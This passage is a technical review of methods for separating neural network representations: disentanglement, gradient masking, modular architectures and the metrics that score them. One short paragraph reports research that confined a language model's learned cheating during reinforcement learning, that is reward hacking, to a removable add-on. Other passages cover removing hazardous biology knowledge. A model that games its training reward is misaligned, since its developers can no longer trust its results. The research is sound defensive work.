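from the boundary, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the noise is 0.2 and the network has made four observations, so that σ/√t is 0.1. If it gives a probability of 84% that the size exceeds 0.2, the estimate lies one standard error past the boundary, at 0.3. If it also gives 50% for the question whether size plus position exceeds zero, the estimate lies on that boundary, so the position is −0.3. Two distances fix a point in a plane, and D distances from suitable boundaries fix a point in D dimensions.

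This argument depends on noise. Without it, an optimal network outputs 1, meaning complete certainty, whether the size is 0.21 or 0.5. Its outputs then carry no information about distances, so the tasks don't force the network to represent them.

Vafidis and colleagues tested the prediction in recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each observation, and in small versions of the GPT-2 language model architecture. They froze each network, trained a linear readout on three quarters of the factor space and tested it on the remaining quarter. With two factors, the recurrent networks' readouts explained a median of 96% of the variance in the unseen quarter, compared with 97% for readouts trained on all four quarters. Generalisation was poor with fewer tasks than factors and improved once there were as many tasks as factors. From that point on, the factors' directions were close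 to perpendicular in the GPT-2 networks, but the recurrent networks needed many more tasks to reach this.

Adding more noise during training also improved generalisation. Recurrent networks trained on three tasks with stronger noise generalised as well as networks trained on twelve tasks with weaker noise, although their accuracy during training fell to the low 90s in percentage terms.

The tasks separate factors along different directions in the network's internal state, not into different units. Single units in both kinds of network responded to both factors, so a score based on finding one factor per unit could miss the separation. The theorem also covers only factors that the tasks depend on. If every task for the gripper concerned size, the network could discard position. The network also has to solve the tasks simultaneously, from the same internal state, because a network that does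 one task at a time may form a separate solution for each.

### Non-negative and sparse features

A limit on the activations can tie factors to individual units without any task labels. *Contrastive learning* trains an encoder f to give similar codes to two altered copies of an image, x and x⁺, and dissimilar codes to different images, x and x⁻. One version minimises

−2 f(x)·f(x⁺) + (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

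averaged over the images. This loss depends only on inner products, which are the same after any rotation, so it leaves the units as arbitrary as ordinary training does. The non-negative version sets every negative activation to zero before computing the loss. Two codes without negative numbers can have an inner product of zero only if no unit is active in both. Pushing unrelated images apart then means giving them different units.

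The nonnegativity constraint rules out rotations only if the data come close enough to the axes. If some objects produce the code (1, 0) and others (0, 1), any small rotation makes one of the activations negative. If both activations always lie between 0.5 and 1, the code can rotate by up to 26 degrees in either direction without violating the constraint. The method therefore suits features that are often absent, such as a wheel or a handle, better than continuous factors such as size, which every object has.

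The choice of alterations also affects what the encoder discards. If the altered copies are random crops of an image, an object's position differs between them, and discarding that position lowers the loss. That would suit the gripper's width readout but not the arm, which needs the position.

A *sparse autoencoder* separates features in a network that has already finished training. It takes the activity x of one layer and computes

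z = TopK(W(x − b))  x̂ = Dz + b

where W, D and b are learned. The code z usually has many more units than the layer has dimensions. The TopK step keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. The aim is a set of *monosemantic* features, each of which responds to only one meaning. Whether such features make a classifier more robust to noise is a separate question, which needs its own tests.

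The extra units matter because a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, but a linear readout along any one of them also picks up −0.5 times each of the others. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, the three inner products are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. A sparse autoencoder with K = 1 keeps the 0.8 and removes the interference. If the second feature is also active, with strength 0.6, the first inner product drops to 0.5 and the second is 0.2. The autoencoder keeps only the 0.5, so it understates the first feature and misses the second. Sparse codes therefore depend on few features being active at a time. Slight noise can also change which value survives the TopK step when two are nearly equal.

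A large reconstruction error and units that never become active are both signs that a sparse autoencoder has failed. A low error alone is weak evidence of success, because a code can reconstruct the activity well even if its units still respond to several unrelated things. Training the autoencoder does not change the original network, so the gripper's readout benefits only if the builder feeds it z or x̂ instead of the original activity. Using x̂ also introduces reconstruction error.

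### Noise that forces a choice between modules

Separating functions requires a different training method, because the network has to learn which module should handle each input. Whitney's *controller-function network* has a controller that reads the input and assigns a weight to each of several single-layer modules. Every module processes the input, and the output is the weighted sum of their results. Such a network trains easily, but it tends to blend all its modules. Forcing it to use only one module per input from the start makes training much harder, because the modules do not yet differ.

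Whitney moved gradually from blending to choosing. During training he added noise to each weight w, raised the result to a power γ and rescaled the weights to sum to 1:

w′ᵢ = (wᵢ + noise)^γ / Σⱼ (wⱼ + noise)^γ

The exponent starts low and rises on a schedule. Sharpening alone would achieve little, because the controller could learn to output flatter weights that sharpen into the same blend. Adding noise before sharpening makes such blends unreliable. If the controller outputs an even split and noise changes it to 0.49 and 0.51, an exponent of 100 turns these weights into 0.018 and 0.982, so a tiny random change decides which module runs. To get a predictable output, the controller has to clearly favor one module, for example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which select the same module every time.

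Whitney measured independence by the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of squared weights. With eight modules, this score is 0.35 when all modules have equal weight and 1.0 when each input uses exactly one. With noise and sharpening, the network's choices were fully binary by the end of training, a score of 1.0, and each of the simple vector functions in his test had its own module. The score is also 1.0 if the controller sends every input to the same module, so showing that the functions are separated requires checking which module each one uses. The inputs for the different functions looked alike, so the controller also needed a cue about which function to apply.

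The separation protected the controller-function network against one kind of disturbance, further training. When Whitney retrained a conventional network on one of its tasks, that network forgot the others, while the controller-function network forgot almost nothing. A module with a weight near zero receives almost no error signal, so training on another task hardly changes it.

### Masking gradients

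The builder can apply the same principle more directly by choosing which units receive the error signal. Training computes a *gradient*, which gives the change in each weight that would reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it. The mask doesn't change the activations, so all units still help process every example, but only the chosen units learn from it.

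In their simplest experiment, an autoencoder compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers. The digits 0 to 4 trained only the top half of the code, and 5 to 9 only the bottom half, with an added penalty on total activity. The team then trained new decoders on one half at a time. The decoder for the bottom half rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. An autoencoder trained on only one of the two groups can also rebuild the other, so the data alone does not produce this separation.

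Masking can work even if the labels cover only part of the relevant data. In a language model, Cloud and colleagues restricted learning from the word "California" to a single dimension in several layers. The words most closely aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although learning from those words had not been restricted. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. Once the chosen units have learned something useful for related examples, they reduce the error on those examples too, which leaves less for other units to learn.

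Deleting the chosen units tests how well training separated the representations, and early results were mixed. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team masked learning from 20 words related to virology and then deleted the chosen units. The loss (prediction error) rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general texts. The expected difference appeared only after 32 steps of repair training on general text. Even with some retraining on virology, the loss on virology texts remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general texts. The deleted units had therefore mattered for both kinds of text, and the rest of the network had to learn to work without them.

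In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) built that lesson into the training. Examples with the target label update only the dedicated units. Some of the other examples are processed with the dedicated units switched off, so the remaining units must perform well alone. Unlabelled examples use and update all units. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block for biology. After they deleted the dedicated units, the model was worse at biology than models that had never seen the biology articles, probably because other articles also contain biology, and absorption drew some of it into those units. General performance fell slightly, as much as it would have if the model had been trained with about 5% less compute.

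Knowledge that has merely become hard to express comes back quickly with further training. Shilov and colleagues' model needed 92 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text to regain the performance of an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a topic's internal representations after training, needed 13 million. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, the team measured how much unlabelled Spanish text leaked into the rest of the network. In the largest model (64 million parameters), the leak was at most 2% of the text's normal effect when up to 40% of the Spanish lacked labels. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more.

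In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, giving each of four specialist subjects its own small module. Removing a module gave nearly the same result as leaving its subject out of the training data, and one training run replaced five. But when the labels were complete, a simpler method worked about as well. This method involves training the main network without the specialist data, freezing it and then training a small add-on for each subject.

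Masking was clearly better when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measure how much of a subject remains as the fraction of an ordinary training run that would have produced the same loss. That fraction was 0.60 for masking and 0.85 for both the add-ons and data filtering. Performance also held up with all four masked modules active, whereas the add-ons interfered with one another.

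These methods must be used from the start of training, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted masking to finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, or experts. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that were used more for the target subject than for general text. They then trained the model so that target examples updated only the new experts and general examples updated only the old ones. Extra penalties trained the router to keep the two kinds of example apart.

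Their control experiment is the most informative part for judging whether the knowledge was separated. In one model, deleting the new experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at 78.9%. General knowledge hardly changed in either case. The new experts therefore mattered more to the biology score than the old ones, but 64.3% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The score fell to 29.6% only after RMU was used to remove hazardous knowledge from the remaining network. Restoring the deleted experts then raised it to 61.9%, so the experts and the rest of the network had probably held some of the same knowledge.

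Deleting experts sometimes harmed other abilities too. In another of their models, deleting the cybersecurity experts lowered scores by 9.5 percentage points on both the hacking test and a test of arithmetic word problems. The separation was also not permanent. After ordinary further training on other material, the first model's biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, although scores for the best competing methods rose to more than 75%.

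Masking can also isolate unwanted behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined a language model's learned cheating to an add-on during reinforcement learning. Deleting the add-on removed nearly all the cheating while keeping the model's improvement on the task.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the builder knows about the data. For the gripper, batches that vary one factor are the obvious starting point, because a builder can photograph the same object in many places. Training on several tasks with noisy observations suits an agent that has many tasks but no list of factors, as long as its readouts are linear and don't need each factor to have its own unit. Gradient masking is the best supported of these methods for confining a whole subject or skill to a removable part of the network,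 especially when labels are incomplete.

| Method | What it separates | What the builder supplies | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE or total correlation | Factors, by unit | Images, plus some factor labels to choose a good run | Blurred images, collapsed units, correlated means |
| Batches that vary one factor | Chosen factors, by unit | Knowledge of which factor varies in each batch | Output jumps or other properties change when the chosen unit changes |
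| Many simultaneous tasks | Factors, by direction | Noisy observations and at least as many suitable tasks as factors | A linear readout fails on factor values outside its training range |
| Non-negative contrastive loss | Features that are often absent, by unit | Altered copies of each input | Units respond to unrelated inputs |
| Top-K sparse autoencoder | Features, by unit of an added layer | A trained network and a value for K | Large reconstruction error, inactive units |
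| Noise with sharpening | Functions, by module | Several tasks and a cue for each | Blended modules, or one module for everything |
| Gradient masking | Subjects, skills or behaviours, by chosen units or modules | Labels for at least part of the data | After deletion, the target survives or other abilities suffer |

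## Architectures that separate representations

The methods described so far shape what an ordinary network learns. A designer can also divide the network into modules before training starts, so that the wiring determines which paths a disturbance can take. But training still determines which information each module represents, and the division doesn't protect a readout from noise that arises inside a module it relies on.

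### Modules that compete for the input

A standard recurrent network updates its whole hidden state at every time step, so an irrelevant event can disturb everything it has stored. To keep k independent processes fully separate, such a network would need a fraction (k − 1)/k of its recurrent weights to be exactly zero, or five sixths for six processes. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) argued that when data are limited, it is better to build this structure in than to rely on training to produce it.

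Their design divides the hidden state among several modules, each a small recurrent network with its own weights. At each time step, every module computes a query vector from its current state, and the network compares it with vectors that describe the parts of the input. The input also includes an element filled with zeros. The modules that put the least attention on this element, for example three out of six, get access to the input and update their states. The other modules keep their states unchanged. The updated modules can then read from the states of all the modules, also through attention.

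If a person walks past the gripper's camera, one module could register the movement while another retains the object's size. The design allows this separation but doesn't guarantee it. In one test, each module received one horizontal strip of a scene with four moving balls. Early in training, the active modules tended to be those with a ball in their strip, but this pattern weakened as the network's predictions improved.

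Goyal and colleagues tested resistance to distractors in a gridworld, where an agent sees only a few squares ahead and has to fetch a particular object among others. When the distractors were familiar from training, the modular agent performed perfectly, while an agent built on an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, performed poorly. The modular agent did worse with new kinds of distractor, but still much better than the LSTM agent. The researchers credit attention, which can keep a distractor out of most modules. But the LSTM had neither modules nor attention, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

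In another experiment, the team trained networks to control a simulated running robot from images by imitating an expert, then added noise to the robot's joints at test time.

| Network | Reward without noise | Reward with noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 | 2,500 | 46% |
| Six modules, three active per step | 5,300 | 3,800 | 72% |
| Six modules, all active | 5,500 | 2,700 | 49% |
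| Modules without attention to the input | 5,400 | 3,200 | 59% |

Six modules with separate weights that all updated at every step were hardly more robust than the LSTM. Most of the gain in robustness came from updating only some of the modules at each step.

The right number of active modules is hard to predict. In one test, networks read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. They were trained on 14 × 14 images and then tested on larger ones. At 19 × 19, accuracy was 73% with four of six modules active, 43% with five and 56% with all six, while the better of two LSTMs reached 52%. Modules can also be too strictly separated. In a test of copying digits after a long gap, the full design solved the task perfectly, but most versions whose modules could not read from one another failed to learn even the training task.

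Goyal and colleagues also tested damage by masking one module at a time in a network that predicted the motion of bouncing digits. When two of the four or five modules were active at each step, the rest of the network still made sensible predictions. When three or more were active, the modules had come to depend on one another. The evidence is sample images rather than scores, but it fits the results for the running robot, where sparse updating also mattered more than separate weights.

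In later work by Goyal and others, modules communicate through a shared workspace of limited capacity. The idea comes from global workspace theory in cognitive science, which holds that specialised brain systems coordinate through such a workspace. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, groups this design with others inspired by theories of consciousness and notes that such work typically reports better performance without systematically removing components to find out which are necessary.

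### A selector in front of a shared workspace

A shared workspace creates a new risk, because one corrupted source can spoil the contents for every readout. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, address this with a small selector for networks that receive several modalities, or kinds of input, such as images and text. An encoder for each modality turns its input into a vector gᵢ in a common space, and the workspace holds a weighted sum

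z = tanh(Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ)

where the weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. To set them, the selector first combines the modalities with equal weights and computes a query from the result. It then compares the query with a key computed from each gᵢ and gives larger weights to the modalities that match better.

Suppose the gripper estimates size from a camera, a depth sensor and a touch sensor, and two of the three estimates carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. If we ignore the tanh, the noise in the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4 with equal weights, but only 0.07 with a weight of 0.98 on the clean estimate and 0.01 on each noisy one. This works because the modalities are still separate when the selector acts. After the workspace adds them up, a readout can no longer weight them separately.

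The order of training makes the source of any gain unusually clear. The team first trained the workspace on clean data with random weights and froze it, then trained classifiers on its contents and froze those too. They corrupted the inputs and trained the selector only after these steps, so the classifiers had not been trained on corrupted inputs.

They used two datasets. One contains simple shapes, each given as an image, a text and a list of attributes, and they added noise to two of the three. The other pairs film posters with plot summaries for identifying genres, and they corrupted either the poster or the summary. For comparison, they trained two existing methods of combining modalities, GMU and DynMM, end to end on the corrupted data. All three systems did worse when the corruption at test time was stronger or weaker than in training, but the selector did better than the other two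 at most of these mismatched levels.

On the shapes data, the selector had 4,544 parameters to train against corruption, compared with 92,578 for DynMM and 113,340 for GMU. These figures count only the parameters trained in the last stage. On the film data, the selector had about 60,000 parameters, but the whole system had 7.98 million, more than DynMM or GMU. The selector's small size therefore matters most to someone who already has a trained workspace and wants to adapt it to unreliable sensors.

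The selector also transferred to new conditions. After training on one of the five shape tasks, such as naming the colour, it helped just as much on the other four. In another test, one modality was always noisy during the selector's training but could be the only clean one afterwards. Accuracy fell by less than 5%, while both competing methods did much worse, even with classifiers retrained for the new conditions.

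Bertin-Johannet and colleagues then left one modality out of the selector's training. When they added it back, the selector weighted it much like the familiar modalities, high when it was clean and low when it was noisy. It could do this because it computes keys the same way for every modality and the encoders map all modalities into one space. Accuracy rose, but the test was also easier because one modality in three was noisy instead of one in two. The extra modality helped only slightly when random weights replaced the selector.

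### Agents with a workspace and a self-model

While the selector deals with noise from outside the workspace, Phua put noise into the workspace itself. The agents in these experiments move through a gridworld, see two cues, and have to report each one later, when a signal prompts them to. Their workspace has four slots of 16 numbers each. New information goes into the first empty slot, and a small network reads all four slots together to choose the next action. Information about the cues can affect the action only through the workspace.

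With all four slots, agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes, averaged over 20 random seeds. With two slots the figure was 28.1%, and with none it was zero, because the wiring gives agents no other access to the cues. In a smaller test with five seeds, a newly fitted linear decoder could still identify a stimulus almost perfectly from the agent's internal state with only a quarter of the workspace intact. So at least some of the information survived the damage, even though the agent's own frozen readout could no longer use it reliably.

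Some agents also had a *self-model*, a part that compressed the contents of the workspace, the recurrent state and the planned action into a short summary. The agent's confidence in its answer depended only on this summary. In a separate task, again over 20 seeds, removing the self-model barely changed accuracy, which fell from 88.5% to 88.2%. But the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 92% to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

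Phua calls this a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms function A and spares B, while another harms B and spares A. The experiments showed only half of this pattern. Removing the self-model harmed confidence and spared the task, but removing the workspace reduced confidence to chance as well. The results show that confidence depends on both parts, which the wiring largely guarantees.

For the noise test, Phua added random values to the slots after the agent wrote to them and before it read them. The workspace's activations have a variance of 1, so noise of 0.04 is 4% of their typical size. The table gives the noise level at which accuracy fell to 75%. The main comparisons used 20 seeds and the pilot used five.

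| Agent | Experiment | Noise at which accuracy fell to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace only | Main | about 0.04 |
| Workspace only, with dropout and weight decay | Main | 0.033 |
| Workspace only, with noise during training | Main | 0.035 |
| Workspace and self-model | Main | above 0.50 |
| The same, with the self-model switched off | Main | above 0.50 |
| Workspace and self-model | Pilot | above 0.50 for three seeds, about 0.17 for two |
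| Workspace with a learned bottleneck instead of a self-model | Pilot | 0.023 |
| Self-model without a workspace, noise in the recurrent state | Pilot | 0.063 |

Agents with only a workspace were very sensitive to noise, with accuracy near chance at a noise level of 0.10. Phua concludes that broadcasting amplifies noise, because whatever enters the slots goes straight to the part that chooses the action. Having four slots offered no protection, since the noise affected all of them and the readout used them all.

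Another measurement suggests that a steep readout is at least part of the problem. In the same memory task, Phua measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in the workspace and found median sensitivities of about 78 to 175, so noise of 0.04 could shift the output by roughly 3 to 7 units. A readout this steep would amplify noise from any source, whether or not other parts of the network received the same broadcast.

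The agents with a self-model were far more robust, but the self-model cannot be the whole explanation, because they stayed robust when Phua switched it off and let the action depend directly on the workspace. The difference may come from training, since these agents also learned to predict whether their own answers would be correct. This extra task may have changed the workspace or its readout in a way that remained after the self-model was switched off. The results also call for caution because two of the five self-model agents in the pilot failed at a noise level where none of the main results would have predicted failure.

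### Networks that model their own attention

A self-model can also describe what a network is attending to. *Attention schema theory*, a proposal from neuroscience, holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention. The theory also implies that having such a model makes it easier to understand the attention of others. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether giving a network a model of its own attention makes its internal states easier for another network to read.

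Researchers trained image classifiers with and without an added part that predicts the network's own attention. They recorded the attention patterns of one network, the sender, as it classified images, and made a scrambled copy of each pattern. Another network, the receiver, then learned to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones by updating only the weights in its last part. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on this task.

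| | Receiver models its attention | Receiver does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sender models its attention | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender does not | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The sender's design mattered much more than the receiver's. An attention model did not make classifying images easier, so the benefit did not come from a generally better network. But unlike the other senders, those with an attention model both predicted their attention and used a learned mask to switch some of it off completely. A pattern with many zeros may be easier to tell from its scrambled copy, so the mask could have produced some or all of the gain.

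Whether an attention model helps a network withstand noise depends on the amount of noise. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow a falling ball on a grid where each pixel turned black at random with a fixed probability. A movable attention window was free of noise. The agent also controlled a marker on a separate, noise-free grid and could use the marker in any way.

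At a noise probability of 0.5, the agent learned to use the marker to track its window. With the marker working normally, it earned an average of 1.73 out of 2 points for catching the ball. When the researchers moved the marker at random, the average fell to −0.03. The marker only roughly matched the window's position, but an agent with an exact copy wired in scored about the same.

The marker helped most at a noise probability of 0.5. At a probability of 1, every pixel outside the window is black, so the window stands out and the agent hardly needs a separate record of the window's position. An attention model is therefore most useful when the input does not reveal where attention is. Exactly how the benefit varies with noise is uncertain, because Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each of five noise levels.

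*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) puts an attention model inside a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The attention model compresses the attention scores, replaces the result with the closest code in a learned list, and reconstructs the scores from that code. Small changes in the scores should often lead to the same code. But the network adds the reconstruction to the original scores, so noise in the originals still gets through.

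After training on clean images, the modified transformer was more accurate than an ordinary one on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, but only marginally more accurate on those from Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset. Each experiment used three random seeds. The modified transformer was also more accurate on clean images, so its higher accuracy on corrupted ones doesn't necessarily mean that corruption harmed it less.

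Saxena and colleagues also tested two attacks that alter images slightly to cause errors. The modified network did better on all four datasets against the attack that alters the image in many small steps. Against the single-step attack, it did better on one dataset at every strength and worse on another. On the remaining two, it did better under weak attacks and worse under strong ones.

### Noise on the signal between modules

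In Phua's agents, the readout responded too strongly to small changes in its input. *MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a training method for robot controllers, targets this kind of sensitivity. It divides a controller into a "boss" that observes the whole robot and modules that each control one part, such as a leg. Each module turns a signal from the boss into commands for the motors in its part. The method trains both levels to imitate a controller that already works, while adding random noise to the boss's signals.

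Write B(s) for the boss's signal in state s, W for the module, F(s) for the commands to imitate and η for the noise. Training minimises the average of

(W(B(s) + η) − F(s))²

which is approximately the sum of two errors:

(W(B(s)) − F(s))² + (W(B(s) + η) − W(B(s)))²

The first term is the ordinary imitation error, and the second measures how far the noise moves the module's output. The expansion also contains a product of the two differences, which averages to nearly zero because the noise has a mean of zero. The team confirmed that this product stayed smaller than the other two terms throughout training.

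The second error is lower for modules that respond to few directions of the signal. Suppose five motors always have to move a lever by equal amounts, and the boss sends the module five equal numbers, each with independent noise of variance 1. If the module passes one number to each motor, the total noise variance across the motors is 5. If it instead sends the average of the five numbers to every motor, the intended commands are the same but the total variance drops to 1, because the module responds to only one of the signal's five directions.

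Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found this narrowing in trained controllers. They measured how strongly each module responded to different directions of the signal and divided each strength by the largest. Most of these ratios were close to 0 in controllers trained with noise and close to 1 in those trained without it. The ratios would not have changed if the boss had only made its signals larger, which is another way to overcome the noise.

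The reported benefit is faster learning. A controller that combined a six-legged robot's existing modules with a new boss for the same robot needed less than half as much training to match the best alternative. The alternatives included modules trained without noise and modules trained with a direct penalty on their sensitivity. The modules also sped up learning when transferred from a six-legged to a twelve-legged robot. All the robots were simulated, and the comparisons measure how quickly a controller learns, not how well it copes with noise in use.

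Noise during training does not always help. When the team trained the modules with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, adding noise did not make later learning faster. Training noise also did not make Phua's workspace-only agents more robust. Anyone using the method to build a noise-tolerant gripper still has to test the finished controller with noise on the same signal.

### When boundaries make no difference

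Separate modules help most when tasks would otherwise interfere with each other, which they don't always do. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compared a recurrent network of 50 units with one that had two separate modules of 25 units each. In the modular network, each task's inputs went to a different module, and a shared readout combined the two modules. Both networks learned task A, then task B, then returned to task A.

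Each task was to learn where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter. Within a task, the same angle separated each plant's two positions, so a network that had learned this rule could work out one from the other. Task B's rule was the same as task A's, slightly different or very different. Answers on task A that had shifted towards task B's rule counted as interference.

The researchers also multiplied all the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. Large initial weights lead to lazy learning, in which the hidden activity stays close to its initial form and spans many dimensions. Small initial weights lead to rich learning, in which the network builds a representation with few dimensions.

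With large initial weights, the two networks performed about equally well and had similar internal geometry. The angles between subspaces hardly depended on how similar the tasks were, so low interference did not require subspaces to be arranged by task similarity. With small initial weights, the single network lost much of task A after learning a very different task B, while the modular network kept it. The modular network's subspaces were also closely aligned when the tasks had identical rules, and the angles between them were wider when the rules differed more.

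Korte and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a high-dimensional representation can hold both tasks, whereas in a low-dimensional one the second task has to reuse directions that the first depends on. This is plausible but not certain, because changing the initial weights also changes how a network learns. The experiment concerns interference from later training, so the same rule may not hold for noisy activations or lost units.

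The finding is a reason to try a single network of the same total size before a modular one. If learning a second task hardly affects the first in that network, modules may add complexity without reducing interference. Modules can also limit transfer between tasks. In these experiments, the modular network showed little transfer from task A to task B, even when the rules were identical.

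## Measuring how separate the representations are

Training methods and modular designs don't guarantee that a network's representations end up separate, so a builder has to check. Some measures examine individual units, some score the whole representation against known factors, and others compare directions and distances in a layer's activity. Lesions show which parts of that activity the network uses.

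### Single units

The *class selectivity index* compares a unit's average activation for its preferred class, μ₁, with its average for all the other classes, μ₂:

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) used the class selectivity index to train networks with more or less selective units. When activations cannot be negative, the index ranges from 0 (the unit responds equally to every class) to 1 (it responds to only one class). A gripper unit that averages 0.9 for large objects and 0.1 for small ones scores 0.8.

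A unit can have a low index and still carry a lot of information about class. Suppose there are ten classes and a unit's activation is 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on up to 10. Its activation identifies every class, but its index is only (10 − 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.33. A combination of several units can also be selective, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity.

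*Smearedness* measures information instead of average activation. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) introduced it in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* to compare how three kinds of evolved network store information. For each node (unit) and each concept, they calculate how many bits of information about the concept the node's state adds to those already available from the sensors. For every pair of concepts, they then take the smaller of the two amounts and add up the results.

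Suppose a node holds 0.2 bits about an object's direction of movement, 0.5 about its location and 0.3 about its size. Its smearedness is

min(0.2, 0.5) + min(0.2, 0.3) + min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits

A node that holds one bit about size and nothing else scores 0, although it carries the same total.

Adding these scores over all nodes shows how much the nodes mix concepts. Hintze and colleagues also compute a second sum, which compares the information about each concept across every pair of nodes. If two nodes both store one bit about size and nothing else, the sum over concept pairs is 0 and the sum over node pairs is 1 bit. Both sums are worth reporting, because a duplicate node can protect against the loss of a node without mixing concepts.

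Both sums grow with the number of nodes and the amount of information, so they are hard to compare between networks of different sizes. They also miss information that exists only in a combination of nodes. If one node holds a random bit and another holds the same bit, but flipped when the object is large, neither node alone reveals whether the object is large, but the two together do.

### Scores against known factors

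A test set with known factor values allows a builder to score the whole code. One common framework, *DCI*, reports disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A probe, which is a readout trained only for measurement, learns to predict each factor from the units. The evaluator records how important each unit is for each factor and converts unit *i*'s importances into shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1 over the K factors. The unit's disentanglement is

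Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A unit's score is 1 if it matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The score drops quickly in between, so with two factors, a unit that has 90% of its importance for size and 10% for position scores only 0.53. The overall score D averages the units' scores, giving more weight to more important units. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importances across the units, and informativeness measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors.

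The gripper code rotated by 45 degrees has a disentanglement of 0 and perfect informativeness. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) points out this problem for linear mixtures in general and adds a score called explicitness. To compute it, they train a series of increasingly powerful probes and measure how quickly the prediction error falls. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. If that probe is linear and informativeness is also 1, the code is an invertible linear mixture of the factors, whatever its disentanglement score. Larger codes tend to be more explicit. On images with seven factors, their autoencoders scored 0.72 with ten units and 0.93 with 500, so a fair comparison needs codes of similar size.

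The *mutual information gap* is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative units carry about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy (its total information). The score is the average over factors. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced it as a measure that penalises codes whose factors don't line up with single units. It also penalises harmless copies, because two identical size units leave no gap. And it can give a perfect score to a code that mixes factors. If one unit takes a different value for each of the four combinations of size and position while the other unit is inactive, the gap is 1 for both factors.

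These differences affect which model ranks first. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in tests on images of coloured 3D shapes, a model called DIP-VAE-II scored highest on DCI, while a β-VAE scored highest on the mutual information gap.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on hand-built codes, so training could not have caused any of the failures. DCI disentanglement fell to almost zero for linear mixtures of the factors with one unit per factor. For mixtures with more units than factors, it rose with the number of units, from about 0.42 at 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 at ten. Someone who widens a network's layer could mistake the higher score for better separation.

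Another popular score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with one unit and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues found that it approaches 1 for a mixed code if the factors are strongly correlated, and that a code of pure noise scored 0.83 with only twice as many test examples as units. They recommend using far more examples than units and reporting a random code's score alongside the real one. For comparison, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes DCI with 10,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

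### Directions and distances

The *principal angle* does not depend on which units carry a factor. To find the size subspace, an evaluator averages the activity over all positions for each size and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these averages vary most. The position subspace comes from the same procedure with the two factors exchanged. If the columns of V and W are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the smallest angle between them satisfies

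cos θ = σ_max(VᵀW)

where σ_max is the largest singular value. For two single directions, this is the angle θ from the earlier leakage calculation. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, used this measure to study how image networks represent number and proportion.

The measured angle depends on how many directions the evaluator keeps. Two planes in a three-dimensional layer always share a line, so their smallest angle is 0. In a layer of 1,000 units, two random directions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular. The same architecture before training, measured with the same number of directions, is a better baseline than random directions. All twelve of Cho and colleagues' untrained networks had angles under 23 degrees, far below what random directions would suggest.

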